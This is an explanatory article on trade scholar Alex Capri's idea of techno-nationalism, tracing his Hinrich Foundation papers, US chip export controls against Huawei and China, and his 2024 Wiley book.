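# Alex Capri on techno-nationalism: the Hinrich Foundation papers and the Wiley book

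## Alex Capri, the Hinrich Foundation and the idea of techno-nationalism

The trade specialist Alex Capri uses the word "techno-nationalism" to mean linking a nation's technological ability to its security, economic strength and social stability. Capri teaches at the National University of Singapore (NUS). In 2020 he began publishing papers on the subject with the Hinrich Foundation, a philanthropic organization in Asia that promotes trade, and in September 2024 Wiley published his book, *Techno-Nationalism: How It's Reshaping Trade, Geopolitics and Society*. In both the papers and the book, he argues that states now treat computer chips, data and artificial intelligence (AI) as sources of national power and are reorganizing trade accordingly.

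In a 2021 webinar, summarized in the Hinrich Foundation's *The weaponization of global value chains* (2021), Capri said that the world was returning to "a kind of mercantilist mindset". Mercantilism is the old doctrine that trade is a contest between states, and that a government's job is to make sure its own side wins. Capri argued that governments that think this way about chips or telecom networks stop leaving those industries to the market and instead restrict what rivals can buy, spend heavily on research at home and manage trade directly. In his view, China's state-centered economic model pushed Western governments away from laissez-faire.

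Social stability is the vaguest of the three things that technology is supposed to secure. Capri was more specific about it on *Techno-Nationalism* (2025), a podcast from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank on trade policy. He tied it to disinformation and to the battles over public narratives in hybrid warfare, the mix of pressures that states apply short of open war. The Hinrich Foundation's *Techno-nationalism and its impact on geopolitics and trade* (2023) has a slightly different definition, which puts self-sufficiency next to technological capability. The addition matters because a country can be very good at a technology and still depend on foreigners for it. Taiwan, for example, makes the world's most advanced chips on machines that it buys from abroad.

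### Capri's career and the Foundation

Capri came to the subject through customs work. He was a trade specialist at the US Treasury and the US Customs Service before he became a consultant, according to Erixon's *Techno-Nationalism*, the notes to the ECIPE podcast. From 2007 to 2012 he was the partner leading KPMG's trade and customs practice for Asia-Pacific, based in Hong Kong, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Alex Capri*. He was also a director in a similar practice at PwC. The National Press Foundation, which had him brief journalists on techno-nationalism as early as 2020, lists customs valuation, free trade agreements, export controls and sanctions among his fields. Specialists in these fields work out what a product is, where its parts come from and whether it may cross a border. Most writers on geopolitics have a different training and tend to start with the state, turning to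 the firm later, if ever.

The World Economic Forum's author page, *Alexander Capri*, listed him as a senior lecturer at NUS in August 2026. The Indian Speaker Bureau's *Alex Capri* listed him in May 2026 as managing director of an advisory firm, CAPA INT'L, though a speakers' agency is a weak authority. His other posts are harder to date. The Hinrich Foundation's profile calls him a research fellow, but it also describes the 2024 book as forthcoming. Capri (2025), *Alex Capri Interview*, lists him as a fellow there in February 2025. Erixon's notes, from the same year, add a senior fellowship at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defense and security think tank, and a board seat at Purdue University's Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy.

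Capri has also sold advice on the subject. When his report on American chipmaking appeared in 2021, he was a senior advisor at the consultancy BowerGroupAsia. The firm's *Semiconductors, Supply Chains and Techno-Nationalism* presented the report to clients, with his email address at the bottom. Consultants in this field benefit when executives take political risk seriously. That is a reason to check his forecasts against what happened, though it is not evidence against his account.

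Merle A. Hinrich, who spent five decades in trade publishing, set up the Hinrich Foundation in 2012, according to the foundation's *Our story*. The foundation describes itself as a not-for-profit funded by an endowment. Its stated mission of strengthening the global trading system includes "opposing protectionism and the weaponization of trade". It can seem at first an odd publisher for Capri, who writes about the weaponization of trade as a fact to plan around and by 2025 was telling ECIPE's listeners that the old objections to industrial policy needed rethinking.

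The Foundation's publications carry a disclaimer that their authors are solely responsible for the facts, views and recommendations in them, and its collection on techno-nationalism includes conflicting views. One article treats American attempts to fence off chip production as bad economics, another defends US industrial policy, and a third proposes a "techno-globalist" alternative to decoupling. Capri's papers are best read as his own argument, published by an organization that favors open trade.

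### An older word

The term "techno-nationalism" predates Capri. Park, in *The Review Article on Technonationalism* (2022), credits its first use to the American economist Robert Reich, in 1987, in connection with a dispute over the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu's plan to buy Fairchild. Fairchild was an American chipmaker that supplied parts for military equipment, including the communication systems used to control nuclear missiles. The defense secretary, the commerce secretary and the Central Intelligence Agency all pressed the White House to stop the purchase, and Fairchild called it off. The Canadian scholar Maurice Charland had written of "technological nationalism" in 1986, but he meant the belief that a railway and a broadcasting network could hold Canada together.

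The quarrel over Fairchild came as American chipmakers were losing market share. According to the Cato Institute, American producers' share of the open chip market fell from 60 percent in 1975 to under 50 percent in 1985, while the Japanese share doubled from 20 to 40 percent. In 1986 the two governments signed an agreement meant to help American chipmakers, and in February 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned of the military's dependence on foreign semiconductors. Reich himself was apparently not a techno-nationalist. That May the Los Angeles Times' *A Plea to Revamp National Psyche* described him as wanting Americans to see the Pacific as an ocean of opportunity again.

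Scholars then took up the word and gave it different meanings. According to Park, Richard Samuels was the first to develop it into a proper concept. Samuels used it for the belief, deeply rooted in Japan, that technology is fundamental to national security, so a country must learn to make foreign technologies itself, spread them through its economy and build up its own ability to invent. In *Techno-nationalism and techno-globalism*, Ostry and Nelson (1995) used it more broadly, for the habit among rich countries, the United States and France as much as Japan, of favoring their own high-tech firms. They saw a risk of trade and subsidy wars, since firms can recover the cost of advanced research only if they can also sell and invest abroad.

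Their title supplied the opposing term, techno-globalism, the view that technology and capital now flow so freely across borders that national technology policy is futile or harmful. Tonelson, in *The Perils Of Techno-Globalism* (1995), attacked it as an ideology and counted Reich, by then US labor secretary, among its most influential promoters. Reich had argued that multinationals would put their factories and laboratories wherever they found skilled workers, so a government should invest in its workforce and worry less about who owned the firms. Tonelson replied that American multinationals still did only 12.7 percent of their research and development abroad in 1991, up from 8.7 percent in 1982. He also anticipated Capri by arguing that countries can depend on each other on very unequal terms, and that it takes national power to settle whose terms prevail.

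The historian David Edgerton thought both camps were wrong. In *The Contradictions of Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism* (Edgerton, 2007), he treats the two terms as names for ideologies that do not describe actual policies or the actual state of technology. He gives the evidence in *Nations*, a chapter of his book *The Shock of the Old* (Edgerton, 2008). Italy overtook Britain in output per head in the 1980s while spending much less on research. The Soviet Union in the late 1960s spent the same share of its national product on research as the United States, 2.9 percent, but got few new products from it. Most countries get most of their technology from elsewhere, so a nation's own inventions are a poor guide to its growth. The United States after 1945 was perhaps the one exception, and analysts wrongly generalized from it.

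This is the most awkward part of the older literature for Capri, because his definition ties a nation's economic strength to its own technological prowess. He has a partial answer, since Edgerton's evidence is about growth and rests on the assumption that countries can keep borrowing technology from one another. A government that expects a rival to cut it off has a reason to build at home even if the investment never pays off, and Capri writes about a period in which governments have begun to cut each other off. But this argument defends the security part of his definition much better than the economic part.

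Edgerton also observed that Western analysts used the word mainly for Japan and then China, as a label for something dangerous that other people did. By 2019 that had started to change. Global Asia's *Techno-Nationalism Vs. The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019) described the world as sliding from globalism into techno-nationalism, and called for the US, China and the EU to agree on common rules. That November, Evan Feigenbaum wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) of a "new generation of technonationalists", motivated by the potential of the same hardware and software to transform industry, work and defense at once.

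When Capri's first papers came out in 2020, the word was already in use and had already been applied to the US and China. He added mostly breadth and practical detail. Samuels had written about one country's defense industry, and Ostry and Nelson about governments favoring their national firms. Capri followed the idea along supply chains that cross many borders, asked what it would do to the companies in them, and extended it to data, skilled people and financial markets. He later arranged this material into a framework of six elements, which runs from supply-chain weaponization to a standing "hybrid cold war". Park, writing for an academic audience, insists instead on a narrow concept, limited to state bodies concerned with national security and to high-tech firms, and warns that without the security motive techno-nationalism is hard to tell from plain mercantilism. Capri keeps the security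 motive, but his definition also includes social stability, which makes it hard to say which technology policies would fall outside it.

The term techno-nationalism has caught on. *Managing technological sovereignty*, a 2026 review of research on chip policy, found that studies since 2018 overwhelmingly name techno-nationalism as the main driver of national strategies. The review covers only semiconductors, which is also where Capri began.

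### Chips, and how governments control them

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries up to billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wiring between them. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Qualcomm first design the circuit with specialized software, often licensing ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms. Most such companies own no factory, so the industry calls them "fabless". They send the finished design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to order for other firms. There, machines coat a disc of silicon (a wafer) with thin films, project the circuit pattern onto it with light and etch away the unwanted material. They repeat these steps layer by layer for weeks or months. Other plants, many in Asia, cut up the wafer, then test and package the chips.

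Making the machines is a separate industry. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the equipment that prints the finest patterns, and American and Japanese firms make much of the rest. American companies are also strong in design software and intellectual property, which is why Park locates US power over the industry in these areas rather than in the factories.

Chip manufacturing is heavily concentrated in East Asia. Taiwan, South Korea, China, Japan and Singapore together had about 80 percent of the world's wafer capacity between 2018 and 2023, according to the WTO. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC made well over 85 percent of the most advanced chips in 2022. China has a far larger share of total capacity than of advanced chip production, because most of its factories make older kinds of chip.

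The industry distinguishes older chips from newer ones by node, a generation of manufacturing labelled in nanometers, such as 28, 14, 7, 5 or 3. The number once measured a physical part of the transistor and is now little more than a name, but a smaller number still means a more advanced chip. Each new node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less electricity per calculation.

AI depends on this more than most uses of computing do. Training a large model means adjusting billions of numbers again and again, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Specialized chips do thousands of these calculations at once, and developers link thousands of the chips together. A developer with older chips can do the same calculations but needs more chips, power and time, and at the largest scale the difference can make a project unaffordable. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)*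 (2024) treats the histories of AI and semiconductors as inseparable for this reason. Capri calls the connection the "semiconductor-AI nexus" and puts chips at the center of the twelve technologies he counts as strategic.

A government that wants to use this dependence against a rival has several tools. It can block a purchase, as Washington did with Fairchild in 1987. Two Chinese companies made an offer for Fairchild in 2015, and *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists that bid among those that failed because of the US government's security review of foreign investments. A government can also use an export control, which requires sellers to get a license before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Most export controls apply to particular products, but the US Commerce Department's Entity List applies to particular customers. Organizations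 on the list need a license to receive controlled American goods and technology, and the department often refuses to grant one. The Chinese telecom company Huawei was added in May 2019. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology.

In October 2022 Washington extended its controls beyond named firms. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) identifies this as the decisive shift, because the new controls applied to the computing power behind frontier AI, whoever the Chinese buyer was. Further restrictions followed in 2023 and 2024.

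Export controls work at a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut off others' access. If twenty companies in ten countries make a product, a ban by one government only leads buyers to order it elsewhere. The United States has chokepoints in chip design software and some kinds of equipment, but it needs the cooperation of the Dutch government to restrict the most advanced chip-printing machines, and of Taiwan and South Korea to restrict access to the most advanced factories.

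## The Hinrich papers of 2020 and 2021

Capri developed his argument in six papers that the Hinrich Foundation published between January 2020 and June 2021. The first was a long primer on chips. Papers on decoupling, the innovation race and diplomacy followed in June, August and October 2020, and two more papers on chips, one about the United States and one about China, came out in June 2021. He also wrote for the Foundation on corporate governance and on India as a technology hub. According to the 2021 papers, his book was due out that year, but it appeared three years later.

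### The papers of 2020

The primer, Capri's *Semiconductors at the Heart of the US-China Tech War* (2020), came out within days of a deal that paused the US-China tariff war. Capri told the South China Morning Post that the deal and the technology war were "in parallel universes". His main claim was that export controls, blacklists and blocked acquisitions could change supply chains more than tariffs would. China was especially exposed because chips were its largest import, ahead of oil, and it depended almost entirely on foreign companies for them.

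Capri expected governments to have trouble bringing chip production back within their borders, because companies had spent three decades spreading it to wherever they found the right skills and costs. In his view, states that tried to build national champions had mostly wasted money and encouraged overcapacity. Yet Beijing's methods had worked in some industries, so he thought the United States and its allies should consider borrowing some of them. He also predicted that the techno-nationalist mindset would outlast the 2020 presidential election, whoever won, and by mid-2021 he reported that Joe Biden had continued Donald Trump's policy.

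Capri's *Strategic US-China decoupling in the tech sector* (June 2020) argues that the two countries would separate their supply chains in critical technologies while ordinary trade went on. Its main case is Huawei, whose revenue grew from about $20 billion in 2009 to $122 billion in 2019. Capri relied on a Wall Street Journal estimate that the company had received some $75 billion in state assistance, 17 times as much as its Finnish competitor Nokia. He expected subsidies to matter more to policymakers than spying, for which nobody had published conclusive evidence. He also included the critics' reply that the American company Cisco had received about $44 billion in defense contracts, grants and tax breaks since 2000. Both totals overstate the help, because $46 billion of Huawei's was loans and credit lines, which it has to repay, and Cisco's includes defense contracts, for which the government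 gets something in return.

Capri put part of the blame on Western companies. They had licensed their older technology to Chinese partners and used the fees to develop the next generation. US technology firms earned $65 billion from China this way between 2009 and 2019. The arrangement worked only while the partners lagged technologically, and companies were also moving their manufacturing to China.

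Capri's August 2020 paper, *Techno-nationalism and the US-China tech innovation race*, turns from restricting China to outspending it. Capri thought US funding for technology could exceed that of the "moonshot" projects of the space race. He argued that Washington should put public money behind companies, universities and defense laboratories rather than copy China's centralized system. His precedent was Sematech, a consortium that the US government and 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987, which he credited with helping the US industry overtake Japan's in the 1990s. He also argued that American universities should stay open to foreign students even though China exploited that openness, with only the more sensitive research restricted to the defense establishment.

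Capri's *Techno-nationalism and diplomacy* (October 2020) introduced the term "techno-diplomacy", which he later called tech diplomacy, for the use of partnerships, concessions and threats to advance a country's techno-nationalist agenda. The United States had just launched the Clean Network, a program to remove Chinese technology from phone networks, apps, cloud services and undersea cables, and the State Department said that thirty countries had joined. China responded with its own data security initiative. Capri mainly argued that governments would increasingly choose technology partners by political values, with "digital democracies" on one side and "techno-authoritarian" states on the other. He expected the United States and the European Union to set aside their quarrels over tariffs, defense costs and technology regulation, although the same paper describes relations between them as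 the worst since the end of the Second World War.

### How Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC

Huawei bought about $11 billion worth of chips from American companies in 2018. The Entity List restricted those sales from May 2019. Foreign companies faced fewer restrictions because of a threshold known as "de minimis". A foreign product needed no US license if controlled American parts made up no more than 25 percent of its market value, or 10 percent in stricter cases.

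The primer shows how easily a company could get under the threshold. If a British manufacturer puts a $250 American chip into a $950 underwater listening device, the American share is 26.3 percent, and the manufacturer needs a license to ship the device to Russia. If the chipmaker cuts its price to $200 and the manufacturer raises its own to $1,000, the share falls to 20 percent, and the manufacturer no longer needs a license for the same device. The "second incorporation rule" offered another route. One foreign company could build an American processor into a circuit board that was a product in its own right, and another could build that board into a laptop, which was then not subject to the controls. According to Capri, Huawei told its suppliers to use this route.

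Huawei hardly needed such tricks for its most important chips. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed the Kirin processors for its phones, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. The American contribution was mainly the design software and the factory machines, which are not parts of the finished chip, so a rule based on the value of American parts could not cover these processors.

In May 2020 the Commerce Department changed the foreign direct product rule so that a foreign factory needed a license to supply Huawei with a chip made using American software or equipment, however small the American share of the chip's value. The May version covered chips Huawei had designed, and in August the department extended it to chips designed by other companies. Capri (2021), in *Techno-nationalism via semiconductors*, gives only the August date and calls the foreign direct product rule a loophole, but the loophole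 was the de minimis threshold, which the amended rule closed. He also writes that the change cut off any company on the Entity List, but in 2020 it applied only to Huawei and its affiliates.

Washington could impose this on a Taiwanese factory because TSMC had no practical substitute for American tools. In his June 2020 paper, Capri reported that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA controlled more than half the market for chipmaking equipment, and that Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics controlled 90 percent of the market for design tools. Suppliers in Japan and South Korea could have replaced some of these products, but switching would have taken time and money, and Washington could have pressured the new suppliers too. American customers also brought in about 60 percent of TSMC's revenue. Huawei was TSMC's fastest-growing client, but keeping it would have put the rest of the business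 at risk.

The department allowed a grace period until September 2020. Huawei used it to stockpile, pressing TSMC to step up production of another 2 million 7-nanometer chips for its 5G base stations. TSMC took no further orders from HiSilicon after the rule changed and stopped shipping restricted chips a few months later. By September Huawei had stopped producing its Kirin chips. Richard Yu, the head of its consumer business, told an industry conference that Huawei's smartphone production had "no chips and no supply".

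Capri had written in June that Huawei might face an existential crisis and that it had enough foreign chips in stock to service its 5G contracts for about a year. Huawei's phone business ran into trouble within three months. The case is good evidence that a government can quickly use a chokepoint against a company with a single essential supplier. Capri did not think the advantage would last, because Huawei and other Chinese firms would replace American technology as soon as they worked out how.

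### The 2021 papers and the figures for the United States

By June 2021, a worldwide chip shortage had made the subject familiar to carmakers and the general public. Capri built both of that month's papers around four themes: strategic decoupling, together with reshoring and ring-fencing; techno-diplomacy; innovation mercantilism, or state spending to win in chosen technologies; and the position of foreign companies that produce "in China for China". He later expanded the list to six themes for the book.

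Decoupling had sped up. Washington added 108 Chinese organizations to the Entity List in 2020, twice as many as in 2019. One was SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and officials would by default refuse export licenses for anything it uniquely needed to make chips of 10 nanometers or below. Capri mistakenly cites the blocking of a $580 million Chinese bid for Xcerra, an American maker of chip-testing equipment, as a further sign that Biden was continuing the campaign. He spells the company "Excerra" and dates the decision to February 2021, but the deal collapsed in February 2018, under Trump. His other evidence about Biden does not depend on this example. It includes the Commerce Department's addition of a group of Chinese supercomputing centers to the Entity List in April 2021.

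Capri argued that such restrictions lose force over time unless a government also builds up production at home. The US share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity, however, had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2021. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, building and running a factory cost at least 30 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. Congress was considering about $50 billion in support over five years, but Capri expected this to raise the US share only to about 15 percent.

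That would recover 3 of the 25 percentage points lost, or 12 percent of the decline. He writes in his conclusion of clawing back "about 3 percent of lost manufacturing capacity", which confuses percentage points with percent and makes the recovery look a quarter of its actual size. These are shares of a growing world total, so the United States had to keep adding capacity just to stay at 12 percent.

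Private companies had announced plans of about the same size, totaling $49 billion. TSMC had committed $12 billion to a 5-nanometer plant in Arizona, Intel planned to spend $20 billion in the same state, and Samsung proposed a $17 billion plant in Texas. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, doubted that the United States had the skilled workers or the manufacturing base for it. Capri shared some of these doubts. To make its most advanced chips in Arizona, TSMC would have to move many engineers from its research centers in Taiwan, and he did not think that would happen easily. He still believed the United States could halt the decline, but he thought recovery would take much longer.

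Tech diplomacy was supposed to make the task easier, since most of the companies that Washington wanted to attract were American or from friendly countries. In April and May 2021 the administration held online summits with chipmakers and their customers, and the United States and Japan agreed to invest $4.5 billion together in the next generation of wireless networks. But Capri noted that partners had their own plans, such as South Korea's intention to build the world's largest chip supply chain by 2030.

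### China's position in 2021

*China's microchip ambitions* (Capri, 2021) reported that China accounted for more than 50 percent of world demand for chips in 2020, while Chinese manufacturers made only 6 percent of the chips sold in China. Beijing's Made in China 2025 plan set a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2025, which Capri thought might be "decades away". The 6 percent covers only Chinese companies. Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and TSMC had all built plants in China, so the share of chips made there was higher, and any later test of his forecast depends on which figure is used.

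He was pessimistic even though China had ample money. Beijing had a $1.4 trillion plan for digital infrastructure and intended to raise research spending by 7 percent a year. It was also backing Chinese "mirror" companies to replace particular American suppliers, such as Naura for Applied Materials. But making advanced chips takes more than 50 types of specialized equipment and more than 150 specialized materials, and the leading companies had built up their knowledge through decades of trial and error. Chinese manufacturers were still well behind at anything more advanced than 12 nanometers.

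Memory chips were the exception: Yangtze Memory, a state-backed company in Wuhan, was mass-producing advanced flash memory and could undercut its competitors' prices. Capri expected a glut, and he suspected that Intel had foreseen it when it sold its memory plant in Dalian to SK Hynix in October 2020. He warned that the Commerce Department could put Yangtze Memory on the Entity List, as it had Huawei.

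### The In-China-for-China bargain

Foreign companies could not simply leave a market as large as China's. In 2020 Capri had described how Apple took on another Chinese supplier to get closer to Chinese customers, even as it discussed moving nearly a fifth of its production to India. He expected other multinationals to do something similar, with one supply chain in China for the Chinese market and others elsewhere.

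Capri called this a "Faustian bargain" for chipmakers, who got access to the world's largest chip market knowing that Beijing intended to replace them with Chinese companies. He argued that a firm could survive if it kept its best technology outside China and brought out a new generation of products whenever local competitors began to catch up. His example was TSMC, which was spending $2.87 billion to expand production in Nanjing of 28-nanometer chips, a technology two or three generations old, while planning chips of 3 or even 2 nanometers for Arizona.

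The strategy depends on the foreign firm staying ahead, but Capri's other 2021 paper identifies older chips, from 22 to 50 nanometers, as a niche in which China had made rapid progress. The foreign companies were therefore keeping in China the products that Chinese manufacturers were most likely to copy soon. The bargain could still be profitable for some years, since carmakers need large numbers of older chips, but it does more to delay the foreign companies' replacement than to prevent it.

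### Taiwan and the "silicon shield"

Taiwanese companies made more than 60 percent of the chips that the world's foundries produced. Capri called the island's "silicon shield" a myth and a bad reason for leaving so much production in one place. The term referred to some observers' belief that nobody would risk a conflict that might stop Taiwan's factories, because the United States, China and everyone else relied on them.

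Capri gave three reasons for spreading out production. Tensions between Beijing and Taipei had risen more since early 2020 than at any time in decades, and he noted speculation that Xi Jinping might push for unification around the Communist Party congress of 2022 or the Chinese army's centenary in 2027. The pandemic had contributed to power cuts in Taiwan, and a long drought had reduced the supply of water, which chip factories use in large amounts.

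The pandemic and the drought are good reasons to build elsewhere, but they have no bearing on whether chips deter an attack. Capri says little about deterrence beyond the point that political forces can have unintended consequences. The Huawei case would have given him a better argument. Every Chinese company that Washington cuts off from TSMC has less to lose if TSMC's factories stop, so export controls weaken whatever protection the shield offers. New plants in Arizona would also weaken it by giving the United States less to lose, and Capri was recommending more of them.

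### The industry's objection

Bown (2020), in *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war*, describes a reluctant American chip industry pulled into "someone else's fight" in the trade war with China, whereas in the 1980s it had taken a leading role in the trade conflict with Japan. The companies had a lot to lose, because Qualcomm earned about 65 percent of its revenue in China, and Broadcom and Micron more than half.

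Capri set out their objection in the primer. When Washington bans a sale, the customer turns to a Chinese or other foreign competitor and is unlikely to come back. The American firm loses money it would have spent on research. Huawei said it had already replaced all the American technology in its P30 phone. Controls can also drive production abroad, as they did in the 1980s and 1990s, when American makers of communications satellites moved key parts of their supply chains out of the country.

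In January 2020 Capri largely sympathized with the industry. He thought its best hope in the near term was to lobby for looser rules, and he pointed to 2018, when American companies persuaded Washington to drop a threatened seven-year ban on sales to the Chinese telecom company ZTE. By June 2021 he no longer expected Washington to loosen its rules. He compared the contest to a horse race in which a government can help its own horse run faster or try to slow the other one. The industry wanted only the first, and Qualcomm, Nvidia and Intel had joined a coalition to campaign for the $50 billion. Capri accepted that export controls hurt American firms and gave openings to Chinese ones, but he argued that it was "inevitable" that Washington would combine subsidies with restrictions.

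That is a forecast of what Washington would do, and it does not answer the objection about costs. Fifty billion dollars over five years is $10 billion a year, less than the $11 billion that Huawei alone spent on American chips in 2018. The comparison is rough, because sales are not profits. The subsidies also would not necessarily go to the companies that lost the sales. Money for building factories would help fabless firms such as Qualcomm and Nvidia only indirectly, and Capri did not estimate how much of the lost research budget the rest of the package would replace.

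## The 2024 book and its account of US-China decoupling

The German bookseller Schweitzer at one stage listed Capri's book for 26 May 2022, at 352 pages. The book was delayed, and Wiley published it in September 2024, at 544 pages. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, Congress had passed the CHIPS and Science Act to subsidize American chip factories, and Capri had written more papers for the Hinrich Foundation. The book draws largely on research that the Foundation commissioned. Chuin Wei Yap, who became Capri's editor there in July 2022, mentions papers on data, satellites, undersea cables and the AI arms race, and the book has chapters on all four.

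The table of contents lists 29 chapters in four parts. Part I defines techno-nationalism, gives its history and covers decoupling, export controls and chips. Part II, the longest, covers Huawei, espionage, data, AI, quantum computing, hypersonic missiles, undersea cables, satellites and drones. Part III covers climate, electric vehicles and food, and Part IV covers universities, industrial policy, India, finance and diplomacy. Chips take up about 40 pages in Part I alone. The AI arms race gets 14 pages and the general chapter on decoupling only 10, so Capri treats decoupling mostly one industry at a time.

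### The six elements

Capri explained the six elements of his framework in 2025 on ECIPE's podcast and in *Decoding the Techno-Economic Power Struggle, With Alex Capri* (2025), a podcast from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy.

He begins with supply-chain weaponization, in which a government uses export controls, sanctions or investment blocks to keep a strategic technology from a rival. One example is the American chip controls of October 2022, which Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) call an "economic bomb" because the controls applied to American chipmaking equipment anywhere in the world and left China with few other sources of advanced chips. Capri's term also covers restrictions on data and people, such as rules about which foreign nationals may work with a technology.

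Capri distinguishes strategic decoupling, which is confined to critical technologies, from de-risking, which companies have always done by finding a second supplier or removing a bottleneck. He told ECIPE that G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had to choose between the United States and China, and he expected Malaysia, Vietnam and Singapore to face the same choice.

Reshoring moves production home, while ring-fencing confines it to trusted partners. Capri's example is rare earths, a group of metals needed to make magnets. In a February 2025 interview with the US-ASEAN Business Council, he said that bringing most rare-earth mining and processing back to North America would take decades and would not be profitable without government money. Later that year he told ECIPE that supply chains for magnets and rare earths would take 5 to 10 years to restructure. The two estimates are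 compatible only if the restructuring stops well short of full reshoring.

The CHIPS and Science Act, which has its own section in the book, is the main American example of innovation mercantilism, a phrase Capri associates with ITIF president Rob Atkinson. Capri accepts that some government-subsidized ventures will fail.

Tech diplomacy includes alliances with firms and between governments. The Hinrich Foundation's *What is techno-nationalism and how does it affect trade in technology?* gives the example of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands jointly restricting exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China.

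The last element is a hybrid cold war, in which hacking, technology theft and disinformation continue while companies try to trade as usual. Capri's example is American stealth technology. When US forces killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011, they left behind the tail of a stealth helicopter. Capri says China obtained it through Pakistani contacts and combined it with what its hackers had taken from the American defense industry. He named WikiLeaks as his best source. The US diplomatic cables published there end in early 2010, more than a year before the raid, so they can support his account of the hacking but not of the helicopter.

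The list developed from Capri's four themes of 2021. He separated decoupling from reshoring and ring-fencing, with which it had formed a single theme, and put weaponization first. In-China-for-China is no longer a theme, but it still has a chapter. The Hinrich Foundation's summary of his 2021 webinar said the rise of techno-authoritarian states was bringing about a hybrid cold war, which the book's framework treats as a separate element.

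Capri told ITIF that decoupling and de-risking are "a direct result" of weaponization, and that reshoring results from both. Once a government has cut off one customer, others have reason to fear being next, so they look for suppliers outside its reach. If no such suppliers exist, someone has to build new factories, at home or in a friendly country. This plausibly explains why decoupling speeds up after an export control. It explains less well how decoupling began, because Capri also says that China was practicing "preemptive decoupling" for decades before the chip controls. In 2021 he had also cited Taiwan's drought and the pandemic, which were not the work of a hostile government, as reasons to build chip factories elsewhere.

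### The technology feedback loop and the twelve technologies

Capri attributes national technological strength to a "technology feedback loop" among governments, defense bodies, universities and companies. The government pays for work that is too risky or too slow for private investors. Universities and defense bodies contribute research and long-term projects, and companies turn the results into products. The new technology then speeds up the next round of research, so Capri calls the loop a virtuous cycle.

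Capri traces the loop back to Dutch seafaring and counts the Dutch East India Company among the first techno-nationalist organizations. During the Cold War and the space race, the US government gave companies such as Boeing and General Motors projects that he thinks a free market would never have produced. He puts Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and SpaceX in a similar position today. Government contracts help them grow but also make them targets for rival governments, a situation he calls the "state–firm gray zone".

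His stealth example exposes a weakness in the idea. American engineers needed decades and billions of dollars to develop stealth aircraft, and by Capri's account China got much of the benefit by stealing the results. If he is right, a country can run the loop well and still lose what it produces to a rival that hasn't done the research. This fits Edgerton's finding that most countries get most of their technology from elsewhere. Capri's remedy is to protect the loop, and the book has sections on research security and on keeping foreign students out of sensitive work. Such measures may reduce the losses, but they also work against the openness of American universities that he defended in 2020.

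In Capri's view, the loop matters most for twelve strategic technologies that he calls "power multipliers". They include semiconductors, which all the others need, as well as AI, quantum technologies, hypersonic weapons, biotechnology, aerospace, sensing and advanced energy systems.

In Capri's "semiconductor-AI nexus," AI depends on advanced chips, and chipmakers use AI to produce them. He extends the nexus to data centers and the undersea cables that connect them. A country such as Malaysia can attract foreign investors to build data centers, but the best chips for them come from Nvidia, and Washington decides who may have those chips. A government that wants to stay neutral therefore has to worry about who supplies each part of its computing infrastructure.

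### Data and the AI arms race

The chapter on data builds on *Geopolitics and the race for data supremacy*, a paper published in October 2022. Capri (2022) argues that data is more valuable than oil because its owner can use, sell and analyze it repeatedly. Companies in both democracies and autocracies supply governments with data on an unprecedented scale, and governments use it to watch people, sway voters and gain economic or military advantages. In the book he adds genetic data, which he treats as both a national security matter and a resource for drug companies.

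Unlike with oil, others can copy and use a dataset without taking it away from its owner, and this difference matters for his framework. It makes data useful to more people but also harder to withhold. A government can count the chips that leave a port and stop the next shipment, but a single leak can put a dataset permanently in a rival's hands. Supply-chain weaponization should therefore work much less well for data than for chips.

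The AI chapter is based on *AI arms race shakes tech, trade, and truth* (Capri, 2023), which describes a contest over semiconductors and authentication, or telling real material from fake. Between 2003 and 2022, about 4,600 newly funded AI companies entered the American market, roughly 3.5 times as many as in China. Capri thought this overstated the American lead. China could use slightly older chips, buy on the black market, train more of its own specialists or break up the coalition behind the controls. The chapter covers drug design, weapons, cyberwarfare, deepfakes and chips.

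By 2026 Capri was more worried about the AI arms race itself. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) calls military AI a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer if both held back, but each speeds up to avoid falling victim to the other. He treats all commercial AI as "dual-use", meaning armed forces can adapt it, and argues that both governments have put techno-nationalist aims ahead of AI safety.

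The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge published a collection of essays that warn against describing AI as a race because the description can become self-fulfilling. Whether the warning applies depends on what drives the two governments. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, so reassurance changes nothing. Capri describes a fear of falling behind, and a frightened government might hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. Talk of a race would then do harm by destroying that trust. But Capri also reads both countries' AI action plans as attempts to spread their own technology around the world, and describing AI differently will not do much to change that aim.

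### Decoupling in three layers

Capri's account of decoupling starts with China, where he worked as a consultant in the early 2000s. He heard executives at multinational companies discuss the five-year plans and the "century of humiliation", the period of foreign domination that Beijing was determined to put behind it. China protected its own industries and demanded technology from foreign investors. Capri told ITIF that Western companies and governments had thought only about the short term, although it was clear even then "that this wasn't going to end well".

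"Preemptive decoupling" is an odd name for this policy. China needed foreign companies to invest and stay so that it could get their technology, and in the short run their factories tied the two economies more closely together. Capri's own figures from 2020 and 2021 show that China still depended heavily on foreign chips. Decoupling may have been the aim, but until Washington began to restrict technology, China's method was closer to selective dependence.

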